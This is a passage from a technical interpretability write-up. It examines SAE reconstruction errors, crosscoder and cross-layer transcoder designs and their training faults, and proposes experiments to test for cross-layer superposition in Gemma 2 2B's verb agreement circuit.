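Here zero ablation gave higher faithfulness than mean ablation in all the main layer ranges. Restoring 100 latents per layer at layers 16 to 19 was enough for full recovery. Without any restoration, setting errors to zero hurt the model more than replacing them with their mean, as expected.

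The team used the results without restoration to study what information the errors contain. Mean ablation keeps whatever is the same on every prompt, such as the fact that the second word is always a noun, while zero ablation removes it. The choice between them made a clear difference for errors but little for latents, so the team suggested that errors contain more information about the overall task than about the particular prompt.

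But the two kinds of node would differ in this way even if both held the same kind of information. A latent that is active on 5% of prompts with a value of 4 has a mean of 0.2, so replacing it with its mean is nearly the same as replacing it with zero. An error vector is never sparse and can have a large mean. That mean might contain task information, but it might equally contain a constant offset or a dense direction that the SAE always reconstructs too weakly.

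The dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues suggests a possible explanation for the reversal after restoration. They point out that zero and mean ablation intervene with different strengths on different prompts, and that the data determine these strengths. Suppose one component of the error has the value 3 on plural prompts and 1 on singular ones. If both kinds of prompt are equally common, mean ablation sets the component to 2, which is λ = 0 for both. Zero ablation gives λ = −2 on plural prompts, which pushes harder towards the wrong answer than swapping in the singular value. On singular prompts it gives λ = 2, which strengthens the correct answer.

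Before restoration, the harm on plural prompts could outweigh the benefit on singular ones. The restored latents could then repair most of the harm, while singular prompts would keep their advantage. This would produce both of the team's results, though nobody has tested it on these errors. Reporting results for singular and plural prompts separately would be a simple check. Alternatively, the average errors, which come from undisturbed runs, may not fit the model's state after the ablations. Adding them at every layer up to 23 might then interfere with the restored latents.

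Circuit work on other tasks still relies on the reconstruction error. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) builds circuits from SAE latents in the residual stream of models including Gemma 2 2B, and adds the error back at each layer to keep the model's state exact. In that set-up, between 10,700 and 31,100 latents per example receive a nonzero attribution score. Repeating the restoration experiment there would require ablating the error as well, and would show whether a few dozen late latents are enough for tasks other than verb agreement.

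## Crosscoders and why they are hard to use

Restoring latents at layers 18 to 21 repairs the model's answer, but it doesn't show whether earlier layers already held weaker versions of the same features. Separate SAEs are poorly suited to checking this because nothing links a latent at layer 16 to one at layer 18. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary that reads and reconstructs several layers at once, so one latent can represent a feature at all of them. Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in the note that proposed cross-layer superposition. Kutsyk and Hua wanted to apply one to the verb agreement circuit but could not train one well enough to use.

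### One activation for many layers

A crosscoder has an encoder and a decoder for each layer in a chosen set. If $a^\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer ℓ, the encoders' results add up to a single list of latent values, and each decoder rebuilds its own layer from that list:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, a^\ell(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^\ell(x) = W_{\text{dec}}^\ell f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}^\ell$$

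Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\sum_\ell \lVert a^\ell(x) - \hat a^\ell(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_\ell \lVert d_i^\ell\rVert$$

Here $d_i^\ell$ is the output vector of latent $i$ at layer ℓ, and its length is the latent's decoder norm at that layer. If a latent has norms of 3 and 4 at two layers, the penalty uses their sum, 7. If the penalty treated the two vectors as one long vector, it would use their joint norm, 5. Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum because it encourages layer-specific latents and makes the loss comparable with the loss of separate SAEs. The joint norm gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents in the whole model.

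This basic crosscoder is acausal, meaning that a latent may use later layers to describe earlier ones. Other versions follow the order in which the model computes:

| Version | A latent reads | A latent reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All layers | All layers |
| Weakly causal | One layer | That layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal | The residual stream at one layer | MLP outputs at that layer and later ones |

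The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is strictly causal. Barez and colleagues use "causal" more broadly, for any crosscoder that describes a layer using only that layer and earlier ones. Causal crosscoders suit circuit analysis because a latent's value depends only on what the model has computed so far. Strictly causal crosscoders can't capture what attention computes. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) lists another kind, which reconstructs activations from two different models. Most published work on crosscoder faults is about that kind.

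The acausal version looks the most promising for unfinished features. A feature may be too weak at layer 16 for an SAE to learn, but if it is strong at layer 19, an acausal crosscoder should learn a latent for it. That latent's decoder at layer 16 can then reconstruct the feature's weak contribution there.

### How a multi-layer SAE differs

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* addresses the same problem with a single SAE that treats each layer's vector as a separate training example. Each latent therefore has the same direction at every layer but can take a different value at each one, whereas a crosscoder latent has one value shared across layers and can have a different direction at each.

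The two designs also differ in what they treat as the same feature. If a feature lies at (4, 0) in some plane at one layer and at (0, 4) at the next, a crosscoder needs one latent and a multi-layer SAE needs two. A multi-layer SAE works better when a feature keeps its direction but grows across layers at different rates on different inputs, because its latent can have a different activation at each layer for each input.

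Latents in the multi-layer SAE study were expected to switch on at some layer and stay on, because the residual stream preserves information. In the Pythia models, a latent's activity was spread widely across layers only when measured over many tokens. Over 10 million tokens, the variance of the layer at which a single latent was active was 54 to 86% of the total variance over all latents. On any one token, the variance was only about 1% of that latent's own total. If a latent is active equally often at each of 24 layers, its total variance is about 48, and 1% of that is 0.48. This falls between the variance for equal activity at two neighbouring layers (0.25) and at three (0.67).

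A typical latent was active at very few layers on a given token. This could happen if a feature's direction drifts from layer to layer. To test that explanation, the study transformed each layer with a tuned lens, a linear map fitted so that the layer's state predicts the model's final output. The results were qualitatively the same. Drift may still be the cause, because a map fitted to predict the output does not necessarily align every feature's direction across layers. The limit of 32 active latents per layer could also contribute, because a latent is set to zero at any layer where it falls just outside the top 32.

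### Results on an 18-layer model

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at all layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. The crosscoder had a much lower loss when the total number of latents was the same, but the SAEs did better when the training compute was the same. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

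Both results follow from the compute needed to train each latent. A crosscoder latent has an encoder and a decoder vector at every layer, so training a crosscoder with $F$ latents takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs with $F$ latents each. At equal compute, the crosscoder has one eighteenth as many latents as the SAEs combined. It still comes fairly close to them because much of the structure repeats from layer to layer, though persistence alone could produce that repetition.

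The crosscoder's advantage over per-layer SAEs was largest when Lindsey and colleagues counted the active latents needed to describe the whole model, because a persistent feature activates a separate latent in each layer's SAE.

Crosscoder designs that use less compute involved trade-offs. When Lindsey and colleagues restricted each latent to a window of neighbouring layers, the loss changed almost linearly with the window's width, so no width stood out as a good compromise. The weakly causal version was slightly more compute-efficient than the acausal one and slightly less than separate SAEs, but its performance for a given number of latents lagged by a factor of 3 to 4.

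To see where latents were present, they plotted the decoder norms of 50 random latents across the layers. Most norms peaked at one layer and faded before and after it, sometimes suddenly but often gradually. Many latents had a substantial norm at most or all layers. One latent's decoder direction turned about as fast as its norm faded, another's stayed fairly stable while its norm was high, and a third's changed rapidly although the latent persisted through the whole model.

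The gradual profiles are the main published evidence for cross-layer superposition. Lindsey and colleagues caution that gradual formation "could also have other explanations", such as one layer producing the whole feature and the next strengthening it. They say that deciding between these explanations would ideally involve circuit analysis.

Normalisation makes the decline in these profiles harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues rescaled each layer's activations before training so that all layers would count about equally. The multi-layer SAE study confirmed that the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer in the Pythia models. If the same holds in the 18-layer model, a feature with a constant strength of 4 will appear to lose half its norm as the typical activation norm grows from 20 to 40, even though no layer has changed the feature.

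### What a decoder norm can and cannot show

At layer ℓ, latent $i$ contributes $f_i(x)\,d_i^\ell$. Because $f_i(x)$ is the same at every layer, the ratio between the latent's contributions at two layers is the same on every input. A profile of decoder norms is an average over the dataset and can't show which route the model took on a particular prompt.

The average may not describe any prompt at all. Imagine a feature that the model sometimes forms in one step at layer 4 and sometimes builds up over four layers, each on half of the prompts. If its direction stays fixed and the latent has the value 1 in both cases, the best decoder norms are the averages:

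| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formed in one step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Built up gradually | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Decoder norms | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 |

On half of the prompts, the crosscoder adds a trace of the feature at layers 1 to 3 that isn't there. On the other half, it reconstructs only half of the real trace at those layers. Both mistakes become part of its reconstruction error. With enough latents, the crosscoder could learn a separate latent for each route, but nothing guarantees this. Hua planned to avoid this problem by running gradient pursuit on each layer's decoder vectors, so that a latent could take a different value at each layer.

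A latent may also have a substantial decoder norm at an early layer even though no early version of its feature exists there. Suppose layer 3 computes the AND of features A and B, which are both present from layer 1. When both are active, separate latents for A and B incur a sparsity penalty on two vectors of length $s$ at each layer. If the AND latent writes A and B as well, the penalty applies to one vector of length $1.41s$ instead. The A and B latents then have to turn off whenever the AND is active, which an acausal encoder can detect from layer 3. The AND latent would therefore have a substantial norm at layer 1, before the model has computed the AND. Its direction would also change at layer 3, so it would look like a persistent feature that drifts.

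### Which layers a latent depends on

Decoder norms describe what a latent writes, and its encoder may read something quite different. *fmxcoders* measured the reading side by setting one layer's input to zero and recording how much the latent's value changed. If $z_i(x)$ is the latent's normal value and $z_i(x_{-\ell})$ its value without layer ℓ, then apart from a small constant in the denominator,

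$$S_i^\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{z_i(x) - z_i(x_{-\ell})}{z_i(x)}\right|\right], \qquad \text{functional coherence} = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}$$

With eight layers, functional coherence runs from 1, if only one layer matters, to 8, if all matter equally. The same formula with decoder norms in place of $S$ gives norm coherence. In crosscoders for eight middle layers of Pythia-410M, the average norm coherence was more than 7 and the average functional coherence was about 2. The paper concludes that a typical latent depends on only one or two layers, although it writes to all eight.

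A latent that depends on more than two layers can also score 2. For example, a latent scores 2 if it loses 80% of its value when one layer is removed and about 11% when any one of the other seven is removed. The low scores are still informative, because the crosscoder's loss doesn't link what a latent reads at one layer to what it reads at another. If a feature is present at eight layers, a latent only needs to read it from one.

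The paper's remedy has two parts. It builds all the encoder and decoder weights from small shared tables, so that the weights for different layers can't vary independently, and during training it hides each layer from the encoder 5% of the time while still asking for a reconstruction of every layer. Shared tables alone left functional coherence unchanged, and together with masking they roughly doubled it. For Gemma 2 2B the results were:

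| Dictionary | Squared error | Variance explained | Average score on six probing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 1.58 | 87% | 64.8 |
| Standard crosscoder | 3.29 | 78% | 51.2 |
| Shared tables | 2.03 | 86% | 81.9 |
| Shared tables and masking | 2.07 | 86% | 73.0 |

The probing score measures how well latents detect known classes such as professions, topics and programming languages. All the dictionaries have 16,384 latents, with 64 active per input. The standard crosscoder therefore has to describe eight layers with as many latents as an SAE uses for one, so its larger error is expected. Replacing the SAEs with a standard crosscoder would still increase the unexplained variance from 13% to 22%.

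A language model judged 3,319 latents to have a coherent meaning in the masked version, compared with 405 in the standard crosscoder. Each result comes from a single training run, and the paper notes that the judge is not always reliable.

Higher functional coherence isn't evidence of joint computation, because the training method encourages latents that span many layers whether or not those layers compute anything jointly. A feature that stays unchanged through eight layers gives the encoder eight copies to read, and masking rewards the encoder for reading several of them.

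### Dead latents and failed training

Kutsyk and Hua trained acausal crosscoders with BatchTopK, which keeps the largest latent values across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. They started from an existing codebase and got better results by shuffling activations in a large buffer before training and by adjusting the auxiliary loss, an extra term meant to revive dead latents. They also removed activations with unusually high norms. Many latents still stayed dead and the reconstruction loss was disappointing, though they said this might be the best such a crosscoder can do.

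Dead latents are hard to revive because a latent that never makes the cut contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the main loss gives it no gradient. The auxiliary loss supplies one by asking dead latents to predict the current error. If $e$ is the error and $\hat e$ its reconstruction from a few hundred dead latents that respond most strongly, the extra term is

$$\alpha\,\lVert e - \hat e\rVert^2$$

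with α typically 1/32. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) calls dead latents a significant challenge and uses up to 1,744 of them at a time in this term, in a crosscoder with about 131,000 latents.

Kutsyk and Hua's next idea, which they did not get to try, was to start with 1,200 active latents per token instead of 120 and slowly lower the number. Ten times as many latents would then receive a gradient on each token early in training, while enough training remains for them to learn a useful direction. Others have relaxed the sparsity pressure early on in different ways. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* changes it on a schedule, and *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which compares checkpoints from different points in a model's training, raises the L1 penalty from zero over the first 5% of the run.

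The initial length of the decoder vectors probably matters for a related reason. If the vectors start too long, the first reconstructions overshoot at every layer, and switching latents off quickly lowers the loss. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* starts them at a length of 0.4, which makes the squared length of each latent's initial contribution 84% smaller than it would be with a length of 1.

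### Latents that the sparsity penalty misplaces

The best-studied faults of crosscoders were found in comparisons of a base model with a version trained for chat. These crosscoders have one decoder for each model instead of one for each layer. Researchers assumed that latents whose decoder norm was near zero for the base model represented concepts introduced by chat training. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many of these concepts are also present in the base model.

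They identified two causes. In complete shrinkage, a concept is weaker in the base model, and the L1 penalty pushes its base decoder vector all the way to zero, so the concept ends up in the base model's reconstruction error. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder describes a shared concept with two latents, one for each model. If both have the value α, the penalty is the same as for one shared latent:

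$$\alpha\big(\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big) = \alpha\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert + \alpha\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert$$

To detect these faults, Minder and colleagues measured how much of a supposedly chat-only latent $j$ is present in the base model's activations $h^{\text{base}}$, by finding the scale that fits them best:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x)\rVert^2$$

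They divided this by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Repeating the fit on the base model's reconstruction error detects shrinkage, and repeating it on the reconstruction detects decoupling. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in an L1 crosscoder for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B failed at least one test, while most of those in a BatchTopK crosscoder passed both.

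### The same faults across layers

Minder and colleagues tested pairs of models, but the algebra is the same with layers in place of models. Take a single feature that has a fixed strength at each layer whenever it is active. Under the summed-norm penalty, the best crosscoder writes it at each layer with its true strength minus λ/2, or not at all if that is negative. With a joint norm, it would shrink all layers by the same factor. For λ = 2 this gives:

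| Layer | True strength | Written with summed norms | Written with a joint norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.43 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.24 |

The summed norms make the feature appear more suddenly than it really does, and leave its earliest trace in the error. Finding weak early traces is the reason for using a crosscoder on SAE errors, but an L1 crosscoder with summed norms is no better at this than a separate SAE at layer 1 with the same penalty, which would also miss any feature weaker than λ/2. BatchTopK is the better choice for this purpose because it doesn't penalise decoder norms, so including the trace adds no penalty.

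Decoupling affects layers too. The summed-norm penalty is the same whether one latent covers layers 1 to 4 or two latents split them, with one covering layers 1 and 2 and the other covering 3 and 4. A sudden start in a profile may therefore only mark the point where the crosscoder switches latents. The dictionary's limited size favours the single latent, because a second latent takes a place that another feature could use.

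A crosscoder with a limited number of latents is also biased towards latents that span many layers. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that latents exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. They reproduced the high frequency in synthetic data, but only when the crosscoder had few latents for the number of true features. A shared latent lowers the error in both models, so an exclusive one has to be active more often to lower the total error by as much. The imbalance would be larger across 18 layers, where a latent that lowers the error by 0.1 at every layer lowers the total by 1.8, more than one that lowers it by 1 at a single layer. This puts features that exist in only a few layers, such as intermediate steps, at a disadvantage.

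Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the problem by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared content and setting their sparsity penalty to 10 to 20% of the normal value. Most of the exclusive latents then each responded to one recognisable thing. Reserving latents in a similar way for features that persist through all layers might help layer crosscoders.

These biases may explain why published profiles differ so much. Lindsey and colleagues used summed norms with an L1 penalty and found that norms peak and then fade. *fmxcoders* used BatchTopK and found nearly even norms. Other differences could also contribute, because the models weren't the same and eight middle layers leave less room for fading than all 18. Still, the conflicting results are a reason not to treat a profile as a property of the model alone.

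Minder and colleagues have published their trained crosscoders, but these cover a single layer of two models, so they can't show how a feature develops over layers. The crosscoders' reconstruction errors also affect the output. In one test, they gave the chat model's later layers the base model's activations, after correcting either all the crosscoder's latents or only its error to match the chat model. Over full responses, correcting the error brought the output slightly closer to the chat model's than correcting the latents did, but on the first nine tokens correcting the latents worked much better. On longer text, then, even the improved crosscoder's error influenced the output about as much as its dictionary did.

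### Different runs, different latents

A profile is worth interpreting only if another training run would produce it again. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, with limited training compute, an SAE's reconstruction can appear to have converged while the match between its directions and those of a second run is still within 1.5% of the chance level. Longer training improved the match. Crosscoders need more compute than separate SAEs to reach the same loss, so a crosscoder trained with little compute is at particular risk of learning profiles that another run would not reproduce.

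Shabalin and Piotrowski counted how many latents in single-layer transcoders had a close match in a second run. In a transcoder with 32,000 latents, 9,800 had a match. In one with a million latents, only 22,000 did, or about 2%. The matched latents accounted for 30% of all activity in the smaller transcoder and 14% in the larger one. Latents that did not correspond to a single neuron also stayed closer to their random starting weights, which also suggests that the starting point matters.

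Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only neuron-like latents recur between runs. Their counts support this better for small dictionaries than for large ones, since about half of the 22,000 matched latents in the largest transcoder were not neuron-like. The result is still a problem for studying cross-layer superposition, because a feature computed jointly by many neurons in several layers is unlike any single neuron and so belongs to the group that varied most between runs.

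*Crosscoding Through Time* trained each crosscoder from three random starts and reports the mean number of active and dead latents. These averages don't show whether the runs learned the same latents, because two crosscoders can have the same counts and completely different latents.

### Cross-layer transcoders that skip a step

CLTs are easier to use for circuits than acausal crosscoders, but they can misrepresent how many steps a computation takes. A network small enough to check by hand shows how. It has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and two MLP layers, and it computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer has four neurons:

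$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer has one neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is computed entirely from the first layer's outputs. If both pairs differ, $e+f+g+h$ is 2 and the neuron outputs 1, but if only one pair differs, it outputs 0.

Researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly without using any latents at the second. Eight latents at the first layer acted as a lookup table. Four of them each activated for only one of the four inputs whose answer is yes, and wrote the final output directly. Transcoders trained separately for each layer kept the two steps of the computation.

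The CLT wrongly represents both layers as computing their outputs from the original inputs, which is what cross-layer superposition would look like. In the real network, cutting the connection between the two layers destroys the result.

The training loss helps to explain the shortcut. Once a latent is active at the first layer, letting it write to later layers adds little to the sparsity penalty, and under TopK it adds nothing. With a joint norm, the penalty for a latent that writes equally to nine layers is three times the penalty for writing to one, while nine separate latents would incur nine times the penalty. In GPT-2 small, a CLT trained with the joint-norm penalty had more than three times as many active latents at the first layer as at later ones, whereas transcoders without cross-layer outputs had about equally many at all layers. In graphs from a CLT for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all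 of the influence on the answer traced back to the first two layers.

A text example gave a similar result. Gemma 2 2B completes a well-known software licence with the word "sell". On this prompt, single-layer transcoders have active latents for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling". The same latents were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. The researchers found no similar latents in the CLT, whose graph suggested that the model had simply memorised the text.

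One objection is that the toy function is simple enough for a single layer to compute, and on 16 inputs a lookup table is as good as the real algorithm. A stronger test would use inputs other than +1 and −1, where the lookup table and the algorithm should disagree, and check whether the single-layer transcoders still predict the network correctly. Another is that nobody knows how the model really computes its answer in the licence example, so the CLT could be right and the single-layer transcoders could have added a step. The CLT may also have missed those latents by chance, as any dictionary might.

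The explanation based on the penalty is also uncertain. If the joint norm were the main cause, adding the norms separately should make CLTs use their later layers more. Someone who tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little change in how the active latents were distributed over layers.

An acausal crosscoder could combine the same two steps in one latent even if the norms are added separately. In the toy network, a latent that is active when both pairs differ could write the intermediate results at the first layer and the final answer at the second. Its decoder norms would then look like those of a single feature forming over two layers.

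## How to test for cross-layer superposition

Kutsyk and Hua could not train a crosscoder good enough for the verb agreement circuit, but they described the experiment they would have run with one. It needs an acausal crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B that covers layers 11 to 19, which include all the layers whose errors matter most. The experiment has four steps:

1. Find the crosscoder latents that best match the SAE latents with the highest attribution scores, by comparing their directions and the tokens on which they are active. Start with those whose decoder norm peaks at layer 18 or 19.
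2. Look at the decoder norms of these latents in the layers before the peak.
3. Compare these norms with the scores of the error nodes at the same layers. Kutsyk and Hua would count a close correlation as good evidence for cross-layer superposition.
4. Restore only the latents with a high correlation while the errors stay ablated, and check whether they repair the answer better than the top-scoring SAE latents did.

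In the restoration step, the experimenter should set a latent's strength at each layer to its normal value. Adding that value at each layer would make the latent too strong, because the residual stream carries earlier additions forward. If a latent normally has strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 at four layers, adding all four contributions gives a final strength of 10 instead of 4.

### Why a matching profile is not enough

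A correlation between decoder norms and error scores is weak evidence of cross-layer superposition, because a feature computed by a single layer can also produce it. Suppose layer 13 forms a complete feature, later layers don't change it, and the SAEs at layers 13 to 17 all fail to capture it. The decoder norms and the error scores will both jump at layer 13 and then stay level, so they will correlate perfectly.

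The comparison can use only seven layers, 11 to 17. It has to stop before the peak because once an SAE represents the feature, its error score should fall while the decoder norm stays high. Any two quantities that rise steadily over seven layers will correlate strongly. For example, the numbers 1 to 7 and their squares have a correlation of 0.98.

Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in an activation to an explanation of the network's computation. A correlation between norms and scores supports a claim near the bottom of this scale, but claims near the top require intervening on the feature.

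An intervention can distinguish joint computation from amplification even when both produce the same feature strengths. The experimenter removes the whole feature from the residual stream after one layer and lets the later layers run. The later layers will still add their parts of the feature if the layers compute it jointly, but not if they amplify what is already in the stream.

| Feature removed after layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
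|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength before removal, in both cases | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fall in final strength, joint computation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fall in final strength, amplification | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Attribution patching can miss this difference. If each later layer adds a fixed unit whenever it detects the feature, a small change in an early strength doesn't affect what the later layers add, so the gradient-based scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in both cases. Only exact patching shows that the later layers depend on the early trace.

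In the agreement circuit, exact patching closely matched the attribution scores, which are far lower in early layers than at layer 17. This is some evidence against strong amplification of a feature that lies entirely in the errors. But an error node contains only what one SAE missed, possibly from several features, so a rising score may mean that later SAEs miss more.

### Removing one layer's contribution

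A stronger test has to measure directly whether later layers depend on what earlier layers wrote. The predictions of the design proposed below are inferences from toy examples, and no experiment has yet checked them on the verb agreement circuit.

The late SAE latents that repaired the answer are a good place to start, because tracing them does not require a crosscoder. An SAE encoder takes the inner product of the residual stream with the latent's weights, $w$. The residual stream is the sum of everything the modules have written, so the latent's input at layer ℓ splits exactly into one term for each module:

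$$w\cdot h_\ell + b = w\cdot h_0 + b + \sum_{k\le \ell}\big(w\cdot \mathrm{Attn}_k + w\cdot \mathrm{MLP}_k\big)$$

For the "plural subject" latent, the experimenter computes these terms on the plural and singular versions of a prompt and takes the difference for each module. This difference, $c_k$, is the contribution of module $k$, with attention modules and MLPs numbered in the order they run. If nearly all of the total comes from one module, that module formed the feature at this position or moved it there, and the layers did not build it up together.

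If several modules contribute, the experimenter removes the contribution of one of them, $j$, right after it has written to the residual stream. This means subtracting the multiple of the latent's decoder direction that lowers the latent's input by $c_j$. The later modules then run as usual and produce new contributions $c'_k$. The share of the later contributions that survives is

$$R_j = \frac{\sum_{k>j} c'_k}{\sum_{k>j} c_k}$$

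In the four-layer example, removing layer 1's unit gives $R = 1$ for joint computation and $R = 0$ for amplification. Real layers may do some of both. If the later contributions fall from 3 to 2.4, $R$ is 0.8, and about a fifth of what the later layers add depends on the early trace. Self-repair could instead raise the later contributions, which would push $R$ above 1.

The experimenter should also remove contributions in combination. Suppose layers 1 and 2 each write one unit independently, and layers 3 and 4 each add one unit if they detect either of those units. Removing the contribution of layer 1 or layer 2 alone lowers the final strength by 1, which looks like joint computation. Removing both lowers it by 4, because layers 3 and 4 then detect neither unit and add nothing.

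Subtracting only the decoder direction can miss part of what a layer wrote, such as a second copy of the feature in another direction that later layers might read. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test with the module's whole output taken from the other version of the prompt. This broader replacement can remove too much, including inputs that later layers need for their own parts of the feature. If $R$ stays near 1 under both interventions, the later contributions don't depend on that module. If $R$ falls only under the broader one, the result is ambiguous.

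Each MLP normalises its input, so removing one contribution slightly rescales everything else the MLP receives. Fixing the normalisation factors at their values from the undisturbed run avoids this. Measuring the latent's input is also better than measuring the model's answer, because the answer can respond nonlinearly to the feature and later layers may restore it by other means.

### Reading the feature from several MLPs at once

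Independence alone does not prove that layers compute a feature jointly, because several layers could each compute the complete feature and write redundant copies. Bushnaq, who built the example of pairwise ANDs scattered over layers, proposes a criterion that addresses this redundancy, saying he would be most convinced by a circuit in a real network whose variables or operations nobody can localise to a single MLP.

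The model's weights allow a direct check. If neuron $i$ has the value $n_i$ and writes in direction $o_i$, it contributes $n_i\,(w\cdot o_i)$ to the latent's input. The experimenter adds up these contributions for one MLP at a time, then for several together, and measures how well each sum separates singular from plural prompts.

Suppose each of four MLPs contributes 1 on plural prompts and 0 on singular ones, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5. One MLP alone classifies 84% of prompts correctly. The sum of all four has a signal of 4 and a noise standard deviation of 1, and it classifies 98% correctly. If the model is right on 98% of prompts, it needs the combination. The other three MLPs would be redundant if a single one had instead reached 98% alone.

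Using the model's output weights avoids the overfitting risk of training a probe on the neurons. The MLPs of nine layers contain far more neurons than the agreement dataset has filtered prompts (16,433), so a trained probe could fit almost any labels.

Higher accuracy from combining several MLPs does not establish joint computation without the removal test. Later layers that amplify a noisy early trace may also use other information about the subject's number, which would make the sum more accurate. Evidence for joint computation therefore requires both a high $R$ and a clear gain from combining MLPs.

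### What each explanation predicts

Two further tests apply to the errors themselves. One restores or patches the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately. The other uses a crosscoder to subtract the matched latent's component from the early errors, then measures the score of what remains. The fit that Minder and colleagues used for pairs of models can estimate the size of that component in each error. If an error node's score falls from 2.0 to 0.5 after the subtraction, the latent's direction accounts for three quarters of the original score.

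| Test | Missed ordinary feature | Distortion by the SAE | Amplification | Joint computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore only the linear error | Most of the recovery | Little recovery, unless the distortion is shrinkage | Most of the recovery | Most of the recovery |
| Subtract the matched latent's part from the early errors | Score remains if the missed feature is a different one | Score mostly remains | Score nearly disappears | Score nearly disappears |
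| Remove one layer's contribution, alone and in combination | One module supplies nearly everything | No prediction | Later contributions shrink | Later contributions stay the same |
| Read the feature from MLP neurons | One module is enough | No prediction | The MLP that formed the feature is enough | Only several MLPs together are enough |

The tests on errors can't distinguish joint computation from amplification, because both leave a weak trace of the same feature in the early layers. The removal and neuron tests can distinguish them, but they run on the original model without an SAE, so they can't detect distortion. A researcher therefore needs the tests on errors to check whether the SAE missed a trace of the feature, and the other tests to find out how the model produced that trace.

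The linear split is the least reliable test in the table, because missed features and distortions can each appear in both parts of the error. Another check for distortion is to keep the SAE's active latents and refit their values to minimise the error. If this removes most of the error node's effect, the SAE had the right latents but gave them the wrong values.

The subtraction can also mislead, because an acausal latent may write a feature's inputs at layers where the model has not yet begun to compute the feature. Subtracting those inputs would lower the error's score even though those layers contained no unfinished feature. Checking whether the early layers alone predict the latent's value would not fully solve this, because the inputs may also predict that value. The removal test is more informative in this case because it measures what each module adds to the finished feature.

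### Controls with known answers

Before anyone relies on these tests for Gemma, the tests need to work on networks whose computation is known. Bushnaq's construction provides a network with planted joint computation. A matching network with planted amplification could have all its AND neurons in the first layer, with neurons in each later layer that detect the result and add to it. The designer can choose the weights so that a feature's strength at each layer is about the same in both networks.

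The experimenter would train SAEs and a crosscoder on both networks and run every test without knowing which network is which. Comparing decoder norms with attribution scores should give similar results for the two networks, which would confirm that this comparison is too weak to distinguish them. If the removal test also failed to distinguish them, its results on a language model would be uninformative. A third network, in which every layer computes a complete copy, would test whether the neuron readout can detect redundancy.

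The test must pass these controls, but it could still fail on real networks, which are less clean than hand-built ones. Adding normalisation to the hand-built networks, and letting later layers read a little of what earlier ones write, would show how quickly $R$ becomes hard to interpret.

The restoration step needs a control in Gemma itself. For each SAE latent that matches a gradually forming crosscoder latent, the experimenter picks another SAE latent from the same layer with the same attribution score but no early trace. If restoring 25 of these control latents repairs the answer as well as restoring 25 that match crosscoder latents, the repair doesn't depend on the crosscoder match.

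Kutsyk and Hua also suggested searching for the latents whose restoration brings the largest gain, for example by optimising a mask that switches each latent's restoration on or off. This could find better candidates than ranking them by attribution score. But a search over thousands of latents will find some that happen to suit the prompts used, so the gain should be measured on different prompts.

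### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

All these tests start from latents that an SAE or crosscoder has learned. Parameter decomposition instead splits the network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Each component is a set of weight values for the network, most of which may be zero. Only a few components should be necessary on any one input.

A component can have nonzero weights in several layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* gives the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons spread across several layers. A single component could contain all the weights involved, and removing it should leave the output unchanged on text that doesn't use the fact.

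The method in that paper, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output on a given input. It then keeps only the components with the largest effects and trains them to reproduce the network's output. Another loss term penalises components that are more complicated or span more layers than necessary. Because every component is as large as the whole network, a thousand components for a model with 2.6 billion weights would contain 2.6 trillion numbers.

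*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD) reduces this cost by splitting each weight matrix $W^l$ separately into simple pieces, called subcomponents:

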